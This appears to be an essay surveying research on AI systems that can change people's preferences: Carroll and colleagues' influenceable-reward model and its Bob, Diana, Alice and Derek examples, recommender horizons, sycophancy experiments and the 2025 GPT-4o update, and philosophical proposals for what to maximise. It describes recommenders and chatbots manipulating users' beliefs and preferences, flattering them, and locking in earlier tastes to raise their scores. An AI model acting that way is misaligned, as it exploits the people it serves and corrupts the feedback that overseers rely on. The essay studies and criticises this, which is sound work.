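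Chatbots go through a similar process after they have learned to predict text, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT. The chatbot writes replies, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores reflect, among other things, whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Developers often get such scores from a reward model, a second program trained on people's ratings to predict how they would rate a new reply.

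Either system can change people without being told to, but both methods treat the score as a measure of something fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what happens if the person giving the score changes.

### A model of a person who changes

Computer scientists usually describe such problems with a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a set of them, one for each condition the person might be in. Their model has five parts:

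- *S*, the possible states of the world.
- *Θ*, the possible "cognitive states" of the person. Each one, written *θ*, includes whatever affects the person's evaluations.
- *A*, the actions the system can take.
- *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*), the probability that the world moves to *s*′ and the person to *θ*′ if the system takes action *a* when they are in *s* and *θ*.
- *R*_*θ*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the score that the person in state *θ* gives to a step in which action *a* takes the world from *s* to *s*′.

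A person in one cognitive state can score steps that happen while he is in another, just as each self, in its row of the attitude grid, has a view of lives it doesn't lead.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he stays in his natural state or returns to it. These are his scores for a single step.

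| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he naturally is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The system should never show Bob conspiracy theories if it goes by natural Bob's scores, even once he has become a believer, but it should always show them if it goes by the believer's scores, even when he has stopped believing. This is the same kind of conflict as the one between the musician and the athlete.

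Software that counts clicks doesn't use either row throughout. Each click comes from Bob as he is at that moment, so the total over a horizon of *H* steps is

*U* = Σ *R*_*θₜ*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *sₜ₊₁*), for *t* = 0, 1, …, *H* − 1,

where *θₜ* is Bob's cognitive state at step *t*. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to maximising it.

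Bob starts in his natural state, so he rates the first act of influence −100. He is a believer by the second step and rates every later act of influence 100. Constant influence therefore scores −100 + 100(*H* − 1), while doing nothing scores 10*H*.

| Steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

When the horizon is longer than two steps, the best policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because his objection before the change counts only once, while his approval counts at every step afterwards.

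Real-time reward resembles Bykvist's diagonal rule in that each self judges only its own time, although Bob changes partway through his life. Both need a common scale for the different selves' scores. If we divide the believer's scores by 20, each later act of influence earns only 5, less than the 10 that natural Bob gives to a step without interference. Influencing Bob then never produces more total reward than leaving him alone, however long the horizon.

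Someone might reply that natural Bob's −100 is too mild, and that he should object more strongly the longer he expects to remain a believer. Carroll and colleagues answer that the believer could then raise his own score to outweigh the objection, natural Bob could respond in turn, and so on without end. We would need a reason outside both sets of scores to say which strengths of feeling are right.

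Carroll and colleagues also describe a case in which both selves would rather the system did nothing. In the first cognitive state, the person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In the second, which influence brings about, the person scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Real-time reward still favours influence, because over two steps doing nothing gives a total reward of 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing the person once and then stopping gives 0 + 25 = 25.

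This has the same structure as the case of Ana, whose two possible selves both prefer life at home although she would love her life abroad. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect the view the selves share. Bykvist's argument about Ana suggests that the change could still be better for the person. But even if Ana would be better off abroad, it doesn't follow that someone else may send her there.

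### What counts as an influence incentive?

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with how the person's cognitive state would develop if the system never acted. A policy influences the person if it makes any course of development more or less likely than it would be in that case. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences the person.

This definition is deliberately broad and includes side effects, so a system can have an influence incentive even if its designers prevented it from using any information about how people change. The definition also depends on what counts as doing nothing, which is unclear for a news feed that has to show something.

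An influence incentive is not necessarily bad either. Carroll and colleagues give the same scores as Bob's to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An automated personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When tired, she scores the nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once energised, she scores the nudge 100 and being left alone −100. Many people would approve of the nudge and disapprove of what happens to Bob, but the scores can't explain this difference because they are the same in both cases.

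### Why long horizons reward influence

Bob's case depends on the numbers chosen, but Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result. It covers deterministic systems with finitely many states, in which the person has only two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the first after leaving it.

Let *r̄*₀ be the highest long-run average score per step that any policy can earn without changing the person. Let *r̄*₁ be the long-run average that some policy can earn after the change, according to the changed person. The theorem says that

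if *r̄*₁ − *r̄*₀ > *ε* for some *ε* > 0, then there is a horizon *H*\* such that, for every *H* > *H*\*, all policies that maximise real-time reward change the person.

The system may have to give up a fixed amount of reward to bring about the change. After the change, it gains more than *ε* per step on average, so over a long enough horizon the total gain exceeds the reward it gave up.

Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to him. Suppose instead that he could never stop being a believer. Converting him reduces the system's reward at the first step from 10 to −100, a loss of 110, and raises it at each later step from 10 to 100, a gain of 90. Over *H* steps, converting him gives more total reward when 90(*H* − 1) > 110, which is first true at three steps. A stronger objection only increases the number of steps needed. If Bob objected so strongly that the loss at the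 first step was 9,000, the best policy would still override his objection given just over 100 steps.

The theorem is about the best possible policy, which training may never find. A program that learns by trial and error will learn to influence people only if it tries doing so and continues long enough for the benefit to show up in its score. Carroll and colleagues say it is an open question whether recommenders now in use have found harmful strategies of this kind. Real people can also change in more than one way and can often change back, so the proof doesn't show that every long-horizon recommender has an incentive to influence its users.

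### Why short horizons are no cure

An engineer might respond by making the system consider only the next click. This would protect Bob, since influencing him doesn't increase the system's reward within one step. But some influence increases the reward immediately and causes harm later.

Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as their example. A misleading headline gets a click, but the reader is disappointed and trusts the site less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trusting reader rates an ordinary news story 5 and clickbait 8. After one piece of clickbait, the reader is permanently disillusioned and rates news 1 and clickbait 0.

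| Policy | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| News every time | 5 | 50 |
| Clickbait first, then news | 8 | 8 + 9 × 1 = 17 |
| News, with clickbait at the last step | 8 | 9 × 5 + 8 = 53 |

A system with a horizon of one step shows clickbait, which changes the reader. With a horizon of ten steps, it shows news until the last step because clickbait would lose the reader's trust and reduce later clicks. At the last step there are no later clicks to lose, so it shows clickbait. A system that planned ten steps ahead before every choice would never reach a last step, so it would keep showing news.

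According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and its test succeeded. But a horizon long enough to reveal the drawbacks of clickbait may also be long enough for a recommender to be rewarded for other kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that stops using clickbait when its horizon grows but finds ways to make its users addicted.

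It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube chose videos by how long it expected the viewer's whole session to last. The software picked only one video at a time, but the length of the session depended on the videos it would pick later. Carroll and colleagues show that such a system's choices approach those of a system with a long horizon if engineers keep retraining it on data from its latest version and its predictions are accurate enough. They add that accurate predictions are hard to get in practice, partly because viewers and videos keep changing.

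### What has changed when the score goes up?

The argument so far shows that some objectives reward changing people, but not that systems in use change them. Evidence on whether they do is easy to misread, because a higher score can have several causes. Suppose a man starts clicking on more conspiracy videos.

| What has changed | What might be happening |
|---|---|
| His preferences | He has come to value this kind of video for its own sake |
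| His beliefs | He wants accurate news, as he always did, but now thinks these videos provide it |
| Only his behaviour | The site shows him little else, so he clicks on what is there |
| Only the flattery he receives | He always liked hearing that he was right, and these videos tell him so |

Only the first row describes a change of preference in the sense that matters for desire theory. In the second, as in the earlier fluoride toothpaste example, the underlying want is the same, and the system has served it badly.

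Bob may belong in the second row too, if he always wanted the truth and the system has convinced him of something false. A cognitive state in the model can include beliefs, moods and passing appetites as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief shouldn't normally count as a change in what someone wants. They keep the wider category because existing methods of learning from feedback can't reliably separate the two. So the model may describe very well what the software is rewarded for without showing how often people's preferences have changed.

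### Experiments on recommenders

Researchers first studied these incentives with simulated users. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues estimated simulated users' preferences, and how those preferences would shift, from past behaviour, assuming a particular mathematical link between preferences and choices. Also in 2022, Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender to test a method that removes any direct incentive to influence users. The method relies on side effects being harmless, and the simulation suggested that a recommender's side effects may not be. Such simulations can show that certain assumptions about users imply an incentive to influence them, but not whether those assumptions are true of real people.

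A more recent simulation has the same limit. In *Beyond expert users* (2026), simulated shoppers have no preference about some features of a product until an action by an automated assistant gives them one. The assistant may ask up to 20 questions and show up to 10 items, and it does well if the shopper can then pick out a target item from similar ones. Current language models often failed to help the shoppers form the preferences they needed, even though a single action was enough to form each one. The researchers built the change of preference into the shoppers, so the experiment tests the assistants and not whether real shoppers change in this way. It also judges success by a target item, so it doesn't address whose preferences should set the standard.

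*Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) reports an experiment in which people used three music recommenders that differed in accuracy. A cue marked each song as one to like or dislike, and the listener rated the song from 1 to 9 after hearing it. The cues affected ratings even for songs that people already liked or disliked, and a "dislike" cue lowered ratings more when the listener trusted the recommender.

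This is closer to a change of preference than a rise in clicks would be, because listeners said how much they liked the music. But a listener who gives a song 6 instead of 7 may have enjoyed it less or may only be deferring to a source she trusts, and a rating given straight after the song can't show that her taste has changed for good. The experiment also didn't test whether training rewards such influence. Training could do so if engineers score a recommender on how well it predicts ratings, because its score then rises when its own cue moves a rating towards the prediction.

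### Experiments on chatbots

Much of the recent evidence about chatbots concerns sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

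They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real quarrel they had had with a chatbot for eight turns. Each participant was randomly assigned either a flattering version of the chatbot or one less ready to agree. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which participants read about an imaginary quarrel and a single reply. In one of these, telling some participants that a person had written the reply made no significant difference to either result.

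These are changes in beliefs and intentions. Someone who no longer plans to apologise may care about the friendship as much as before but think the friend was at fault. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported a finding that fits this explanation in an earlier preprint with the same title: the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. So the participants may have wanted the same things as before but seen the quarrel more one-sidedly. Because they had only one conversation, we can't tell from the experiment whether months of such advice would make people care less about others.

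Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In the preprint, they rated its replies about 9% higher in quality. But the study compared people who talked to different chatbots, and they may all have liked agreement beforehand, so these results don't show that the conversation gave them a taste for flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophancy as tailoring replies to quirks that evaluators already have. Training can reward such tailoring without changing anyone's preferences.

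But the same replies that made people surer of themselves also got higher ratings. If developers train a chatbot on those ratings, they reward the change in belief along with the flattery. Cheng and colleagues warn that this could become a feedback loop, though they didn't test this by training a chatbot on their participants' ratings.

### The GPT-4o update

Something like the first half of that loop seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the use of memory and newer data. OpenAI says the updated model flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive decisions.

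OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and went by the users' response. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably made the problem worse. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It is evidence that training on approval can make a chatbot more flattering. OpenAI didn't report whether users' preferences changed, and it withdrew the model so quickly that they had little time to change.

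OpenAI said in its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait, and give lower ratings later. But some users may grow used to constant agreement and come to prefer it. Their long-term satisfaction would then be high for the same reason as Bob's, and measuring satisfaction over a longer period would increase the reward for flattery.

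## What should a machine maximise if it can change preferences?

Measuring users' satisfaction over a longer period doesn't settle whose satisfaction counts when the users change. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant will refuse if it serves the earlier Alice, but place the order if it serves the present one. If developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might instead learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that would make her easier to please. She would then be satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

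### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a machine that can change a person's preferences. The objectives differ mainly in which of the person's cognitive states they use to score each step.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Reason for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The total of each step's score from the person as they are at that step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Over a long horizon, it often rewards making people easier to please |
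| Final reward | The total score from the person as they are at the end | People judge better in hindsight | It permits any change that the person approves of afterwards |
| Initial reward | The total score from the person as they are at the start | A system that ignores new preferences should gain nothing by creating them | It can cause lock-in, or push people away from their initial preferences |
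| Natural-shift reward | The total score from the person as they would probably have been at each step if the system had done nothing | It allows for ordinary growth | It gives up on helping people grow in other ways, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the person's development as it would have been anyway | It rules out influence first and then serves the person | In most of the paper's examples, the best policy is to do nothing |
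| Myopic reward | The next step's score from the person as they are now | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change it | Some harmful influence pays at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | The total score from one chosen cognitive state, such as the person with full information | Some states are better judges than others | Someone has to choose the state, and serving it can push people away from it |
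| Unanimity rule | No single total; every reachable cognitive state must score the policy at least as high as doing nothing | No possible self loses by the system's existence | Often only doing nothing passes |

The last, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. If several policies pass, the system must choose one that it can't replace with another that is better for one self and worse for none.

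Final reward is even more permissive of influence than real-time reward. Under real-time reward, natural Bob's objection to his first conspiracy theory counts against the system. Under final reward, one act of influence scores 100, because the believer looks back on it with approval, while doing nothing scores 10. The system therefore scores higher by converting Bob, even with a horizon of one step.

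Carroll and colleagues also match common training methods to these objectives. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks comes closest to real-time reward. Chatbots are harder to classify because the match depends on what counts as a step. People usually rate a reply after reading it. If each word is a step, they judge the whole reply from the state it leaves them in, as in final reward, so training can reward flattery within the reply. If the whole reply is one step, the same method is myopic. These matches rest on strong assumptions, such as that the system can work out a person's cognitive state from what it observes. Otherwise, training blends the judgements of many people in many states into one score, without anyone choosing how to weight them.

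In 2024, Carroll and colleagues imagined training a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary conversations, and said this was not known to be common. A year later, OpenAI's update to GPT-4o included a reward based on such ratings. This would come close to real-time reward if training added up the ratings over a whole conversation. But OpenAI also scores replies for correctness, and where a score depends only on whether a sum is right, persuading the user does not raise it. The eight objectives therefore describe only the part of training that relies on people's judgements.

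### Serving the earlier self

Maximising initial reward protects Bob if he starts in his natural state, but it can also cause lock-in, which means holding a person to earlier preferences by preventing or reversing later change. Suppose the system learns Bob's preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist. If he later lost interest, the system would convert him back against his wishes at the time, because it would still be using the believer's scores.

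Lock-in may persist even if engineers ask Bob again every few months and retrain the system on his answers. If the system has kept him a believer in the meantime, he will probably answer as before. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought. Training the chatbot to serve those preferences over many conversations would reward it for encouraging the patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

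Lock-in can happen without persuasion. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which a robot works with a human player who cares about the team's score but may also enjoy one of two tasks more than the other. The tasks are putting onions into pots and delivering soups on plates, and doing either one makes the player like it more. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who loves onions can get three points of enjoyment from a soup, while one who loves plates can get only one. Suppose the player starts out liking only plates. Under initial reward, the robot has an incentive to keep the player away from the onions, even when using one would raise the team's score, because the player might come to like using them. Under real-time reward, it has an incentive to block the plates until the player gives up and starts using onions.

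Serving someone's earlier preferences can also make him abandon them. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he became a poet, he would turn against the life and score it at −10 per step. Initial reward counts only the ambitious Derek's scores, so the best policy makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him, however much he would come to hate it. If the ambitious Derek scores each step as a poet at 10, a hundred steps give the system a reward of 1,000, although Derek the poet would score them at −1,000 in total.

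Derek could accept being an unhappy poet without wanting to become a poet who wishes he were something else. So his wish to write even if it made him unhappy doesn't show that he asked for this, though someone who takes ideals seriously may think it does.

Natural-shift reward doesn't help Derek. Without the assistant he would have kept his ambition and written nothing, so this objective also evaluates outcomes by his ambitious preferences, and the assistant makes him a poet. Under final reward, according to Carroll and colleagues' table of best policies, the assistant should encourage Derek until the last step and then stop. Presumably his ambition returns once he gives up writing, and he then looks back with approval on a period he hated. An assistant maximising real-time reward leaves Derek alone but converts Bob.

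### A veto for every self

The unanimity rule scores a whole policy by the preferences of each reachable cognitive state, and rejects the policy if any state's preferences rank it below doing nothing. The rule needs no common scale, because it compares scores only within each self. It is stricter than Dominance, which uses only the preferences of the two selves whose lives are being compared.

The rule sometimes allows a system to help a person whose possible selves would disagree with each other. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system can encourage either career or leave things as they are. Taylor would prefer whichever career the system encouraged, but every possible self agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The rule therefore allows the system to encourage either career and doesn't choose between them.

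More often, at least one self objects. Natural Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories, and tired Diana vetoes the nudge to exercise. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) replies that the rule would probably often recommend inaction in real situations, because inaction always passes. But the difficulty comes from the number of vetoes, since people could develop in many ways and every self they could become has one. The fact that inaction always passes would do no harm by itself, because the rule rejects inaction whenever another policy is better for one self and worse for none.

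Some of these selves may exist only if the system creates them. Suppose the system could also show Bob a science documentary. Natural Bob would score it at 20, above the 10 he gives to doing nothing, but the believer would score it at −200, below his −100 for doing nothing. The documentary fails because the believer objects to it, even though Bob might never become him. A system with more power to change people has to satisfy more such selves, including any fanatics it could produce.

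Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule is very cautious. They suggest that if no useful policy passes, developers may need to ask whether they should build the system at all. That question is sensible for a news feed but less helpful for a reading tutor, whose pupils might grow up to despise books and would then object to the lessons.

### What counts as doing nothing?

The designers of a news feed have to choose whether showing news or showing clickbait counts as inaction. In the earlier clickbait example, the trusting reader preferred clickbait and the disillusioned reader preferred news, so whichever feed is the default, one of these selves vetoes a switch to the other. The unanimity rule therefore keeps whichever feed the designers call inaction. In their own version of the example, Carroll and colleagues treat news as the default and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

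Kanwal and Tran suggest choosing a baseline to suit the setting. We might compare an educational program's effects with those of a human tutor, for instance. They also point out that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing course is harmful, as with addiction, where the drug may shape the person's preferences if no one intervenes.

Withholding advice doesn't guarantee neutrality either. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed dilemmas with three language models that made no recommendations and left the decision to them. The participants' average priorities still shifted in the same direction with all three models, towards values with a more personal focus. Participants rated the conversations favourably, and their ratings didn't reflect the shift. The change was temporary and the dilemmas were not the participants'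 own, so the experiment doesn't show what months of talking about one's own problems would do to someone's priorities.

It can be hard to give people what they ask for. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively advances a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. A chatbot that offers no opinions seems to respect that wish, but it may still affect what they care about when they decide.

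### Two stories with the same scores

Carroll and colleagues argue that even with an agreed baseline, a formal model of this kind can't determine which influence is acceptable. A rule based only on the possible states, the actions, their effects and the scores must treat Bob and Diana alike, because their cases match in all of these. If the right answer is to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, every such rule is wrong about at least one of them, however it adds up the scores.

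Some people will think nudging Diana is paternalistic, and for them this pair of stories won't prove the point. But one pair with the same scores and different right answers is enough, and such pairs seem easy to find. For example, someone learning to enjoy opera and someone acquiring a taste for gambling might have the same scores.

A more serious reply is that the description leaves out relevant facts. Perhaps Diana set up the trainer herself, whereas nobody asked Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the cases, but they doubt that developers could collect everything relevant, especially as numerical scores. So the argument shows that knowing how people would score each action before and after a change isn't enough, but it doesn't rule out every possible formal rule.

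The model leaves out what people think of the change itself. Bob can score being shown a conspiracy theory but can't directly score becoming a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues suggest allowing scores for moves from one cognitive state to another. In an invented example, tired Diana might give the nudge −100 but give becoming energetic 300, while natural Bob might give becoming a believer −1,000. These scores would distinguish the two cases if we used people's views from before the change. But Bob may be very glad of his conversion afterwards, so we would still have to decide whether to use his earlier or later scores.

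### Which changes are legitimate?

Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that some changes in people's values are legitimate and others are not. On her account, AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement matters because a developer who worried only about manipulation might have the system maximise initial reward, and so lock in people's existing values.

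Ammann proposes judging a change partly by how far the person determines it themselves. This fits Diana's case if she chose the trainer to become fitter, and it explains what is wrong with converting Bob without his knowledge. Alice's case is harder because she deliberately arranged for her assistant to overrule her, and later changed her mind without any pressure from it. Both the instruction and the change of mind seem to be her own, so the assistant can't use self-determination to decide which to follow.

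Systems that learn from people's moral judgements face a similar choice. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers what to do when people's answers shift over time. If people are gradually forming a considered view, training could give more weight to their later answers. If the answers vary at random, training should use methods less sensitive to noise. Developers need to know why the answers changed to choose between these approaches.

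People's answers may not reveal whether a change in their preferences was legitimate. In an experiment reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), chatbots steered some people towards stricter moral judgements and others towards more lenient ones. The researchers measured how immoral people thought certain behaviour was and how severely they would punish it. The shifts lasted for 14 days, so they were probably not random noise. But a fluent bad argument can change someone's mind for as long as a good one can, so the experiment leaves open whether the changes were legitimate.

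*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) judges the legitimacy of influence by its method. It contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for a given purpose, with philosophical inquiry in the tradition of Socrates. It proposes that an assistant should help people examine their views instead of leading them to a chosen conclusion. That would work well for discussing Bob's conspiracy theories with him. It is less suited to tastes, since few children learn to love the violin through inquiry. Questions can also steer people, and the chatbots that made no recommendations still shifted their users' priorities.

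*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) considers people's situation as well as the method. It asks whether they have meaningful options, understand the relevant consequences, can refuse or leave, can revise their aims, and have a say in governing the systems that structure their choices. It warns that an assistant could pursue a person's stated objective while gradually making it harder for her to change it. To meet these conditions, Alice's assistant should leave her some way to cancel her instruction, perhaps after a day's delay, which would protect her from a passing craving without binding her permanently.

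Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and two co-authors go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, rather than aim to satisfy preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. The standards could allow an AI tutor to try to give a pupil new interests but forbid a search engine to do the same to its users. People who disagree about which preferences are best might still agree on such standards. But views about roles can adapt, just as preferences about rules can. People who grew up with AI assistants choosing their friends, for example, might see nothing wrong with that.

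### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran keep an objective for the system to maximise but limit how it may pursue it. The system estimates the person's well-being over the whole interaction, including both satisfied preferences and objective aspects of a good life. It then maximises that estimate within five limits:

- **Coherence.** The system should not create too much conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values.
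- **Later endorsement.** Looking back at the end, the person should not strongly prefer some readily available alternative.
- **Bounded influence.** The person's preferences should not move too far from where a baseline policy would have taken them.
- **Accurate beliefs.** The system should not be expected to increase factual errors in beliefs that shape preferences.
- **Open options.** The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should preserve the person's ability to shape the future.

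These limits can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which the scores could not. If the conspiracy theories are false, showing them to Bob breaks the limit on factual errors. Nudging Diana needn't give her any false beliefs, and she endorses it afterwards.

The limit on influence is the most mathematical of the five. Let *d*ₜ be the distance at step *t* between the person's expected preferences with the system and those under the baseline. Over a period ending at step *T*, the system must satisfy

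*d*₀ + *d*₁ + … + *d*_T ≤ *B*, and *d*ₜ ≤ *δ* at every step,

where *B* is the total allowance and *δ* is the limit at any one time. Suppose music lessons move a child's preferences 0.5 from the baseline for good, and *B* is 10. After 21 steps at that distance the total is 10.5, so the lessons break the limit. A larger change that soon faded could stay within it. Kanwal and Tran intend *δ* to limit the speed of change, but as written it caps the distance itself, so even a very slow change can't go beyond it. If the baseline is a human music teacher with the same effect on the child, however, the distance is zero and the lessons use none of the allowance.

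Distance from the baseline also doesn't show whether a change is for the better. Recovering from depression might take someone as far from the baseline as becoming depressed would. Later endorsement can't always correct for this, because it has the same weakness as final reward. The honest official who becomes wholly corrupt might even pass the test of coherence, since his ambitions and his values no longer conflict. If he had accurate beliefs throughout, only the limit on influence and the concern for open options could protect him. Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a sketch and don't settle the size of the limits or the choice of baseline.

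The objective also assumes an answer to the original question, because if satisfied preferences are part of well-being, the system needs to know which of a person's changing preferences count. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone has a single true reward function that settles this, or that developers could discover it if it existed. Some of the limits are still useful, because a system can avoid telling Bob falsehoods without first working out whether he would be better off as a believer.

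## Would another theory of value, or not maximising, avoid the problem?

Limits on a machine's influence don't change its objective. Someone who believes in maximising preference satisfaction can instead revise either the theory of value or the instruction to maximise. The proof of Ana's contradiction relies only on claims about which lives are good or better for her, so giving up maximising can't remove it. But the careers adviser steers people towards easily satisfied tastes because he wants to produce as much satisfaction as possible.

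### Happiness instead of satisfied wants

Brandt turned to happiness after failing to find a satisfactory way to count desires that change. In Brandt's *Two Concepts of Utility* (1982), a father must choose between a Greek lexicon and a bicycle for his son's twentieth birthday. From age six to eighteen, the son's desire for a bicycle had a strength of 10, and he had no interest in a lexicon. Around his birthday, his desire for the lexicon is 15 and his desire for the bicycle is 5. Later his interest in Greek will fall to 1, while his desire for the bicycle will stay at 5. The father should buy the lexicon if only his son's desires around the birthday count, but the bicycle if he adds up the strength of each desire over a long life. Brandt found the sum artificial because it includes years in which the son never thinks about either present.

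If the father cares about happiness, he can work out how much happier his son would be at each later moment with one gift than with the other. Suppose the lexicon would make the son 4 units happier than the bicycle for two years, and then 1 unit less happy for ten. The lexicon gains 8 and loses 10, so the bicycle is better. This method also explains why the past doesn't matter, since nothing the father does can change how happy his son was at eight, although he could still satisfy a desire the boy had then.

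However, happiness depends on wants. On Brandt's definition, someone enjoys an experience when it makes him want it to continue for its own sake, and the stronger this want, the greater the pleasure. To the objection that this makes his theory another desire theory, Brandt replied that, strictly speaking, an experience has value because the person wants it to continue, not because he wants the experience itself, but he admitted that this was a fine distinction. Heathwood goes further and argues that the best form of hedonism and the best form of desire theory are the same theory, because pleasure consists in believing that one is getting what one wants. Boredom, for example, necessarily involves wanting to do something else.

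Even so, Brandt's standard does better than most on the four tests. It is coherent and independent of the choice, because each possible life has a single total of enjoyment whichever life the person chooses. It also gives no credit for Parfit's addictive drug, since Parfit stipulates that neither the craving nor the injection is pleasant or painful. But if an employer's pill made staff enjoy a dull job, the theory would count all of the increase in their happiness. This is easier to accept than credit for a satisfied craving, because the staff would at least have better days. People suspicious of the pill will still object that the job is no better than before.

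The theory is also less responsive than it may seem. If the honest official became corrupt, his earlier horror would count only through the distress it caused him, and he would feel no distress if he were happy being corrupt. Brandt accepted a similar result about regret, which on his theory matters only when someone feels it.

Many researchers instead use "happiness" to mean a positive attitude to one's life as a whole. On this account, a happy person feels satisfied and judges that their life meets their standards. Bykvist (2010), in *Happiness in a Flux?*, points out that these standards can depend on which life the person leads. Someone might judge parenthood better if they became a parent, and childlessness better if they didn't. To say in which life they would be happier, we then have to decide which standards to use. Bykvist argues that some answers that seem harmless lead to inconsistency,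 and that we have to choose between two principles of happiness that seem equally valid.

Ana's grid shows how this can happen if its numbers represent how far each life meets her standards. If she is happy only in a life that satisfies her while she leads it, she is happy abroad and not at home. If she is also happier in whichever life better meets each set of standards, she is happier at home. Brandt avoids this conflict by adding up enjoyment from moment to moment, without asking anyone to compare whole lives.

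A person's standards can also change during their life. According to a chapter of *Subjective Wellbeing* on life events, people adapt to some changes but not others, and gains fade partly because aspirations rise as people acquire better housing or higher incomes. *Is Happiness Relative?* argues that if people judged their lives entirely by standards that adjust to experience, they would tend to be happier after hard times, because hardship would lower their standards. If that were true, parents who wanted their child to become a contented adult might have a reason to give the child a harsh start.

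In other ways, a happiness standard is a better guide for parents. Brandt describes middle-class parents who reward good marks with embraces and ice cream, and pity the neighbours whose son repairs motorcycles. Their own son may come to want success intensely, avoid manual work and miss the career he would have enjoyed most. If he gets the success he wants, his upbringing may count as good under a theory based on satisfied wants. Under Brandt's happiness theory, his parents can be faulted, but parents who failed to raise a child whom almost anything would please would be equally at fault.

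### Worthwhile lives that people endorse

A theory can deny the employer credit for the pill by counting satisfaction only when its object is worthy. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that people benefit from their lives only if they endorse them, so a state that forces someone into a supposedly better life defeats its own purpose. The endorsement theories mentioned earlier also require the life to be worthwhile.

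In a simple version of the theory, a life is worth the points it objectively merits if the person leading it endorses it, and nothing otherwise. A dull job that merits 1 point is never worth more than 1, however enthusiastic the pill makes the staff. But if a career in medicine merits 10, persuading a reluctant doctor to endorse it adds all 10. Under this theory, changing people's attitudes adds value only when it leads them to value something worthwhile, and many people would describe education in the same way.

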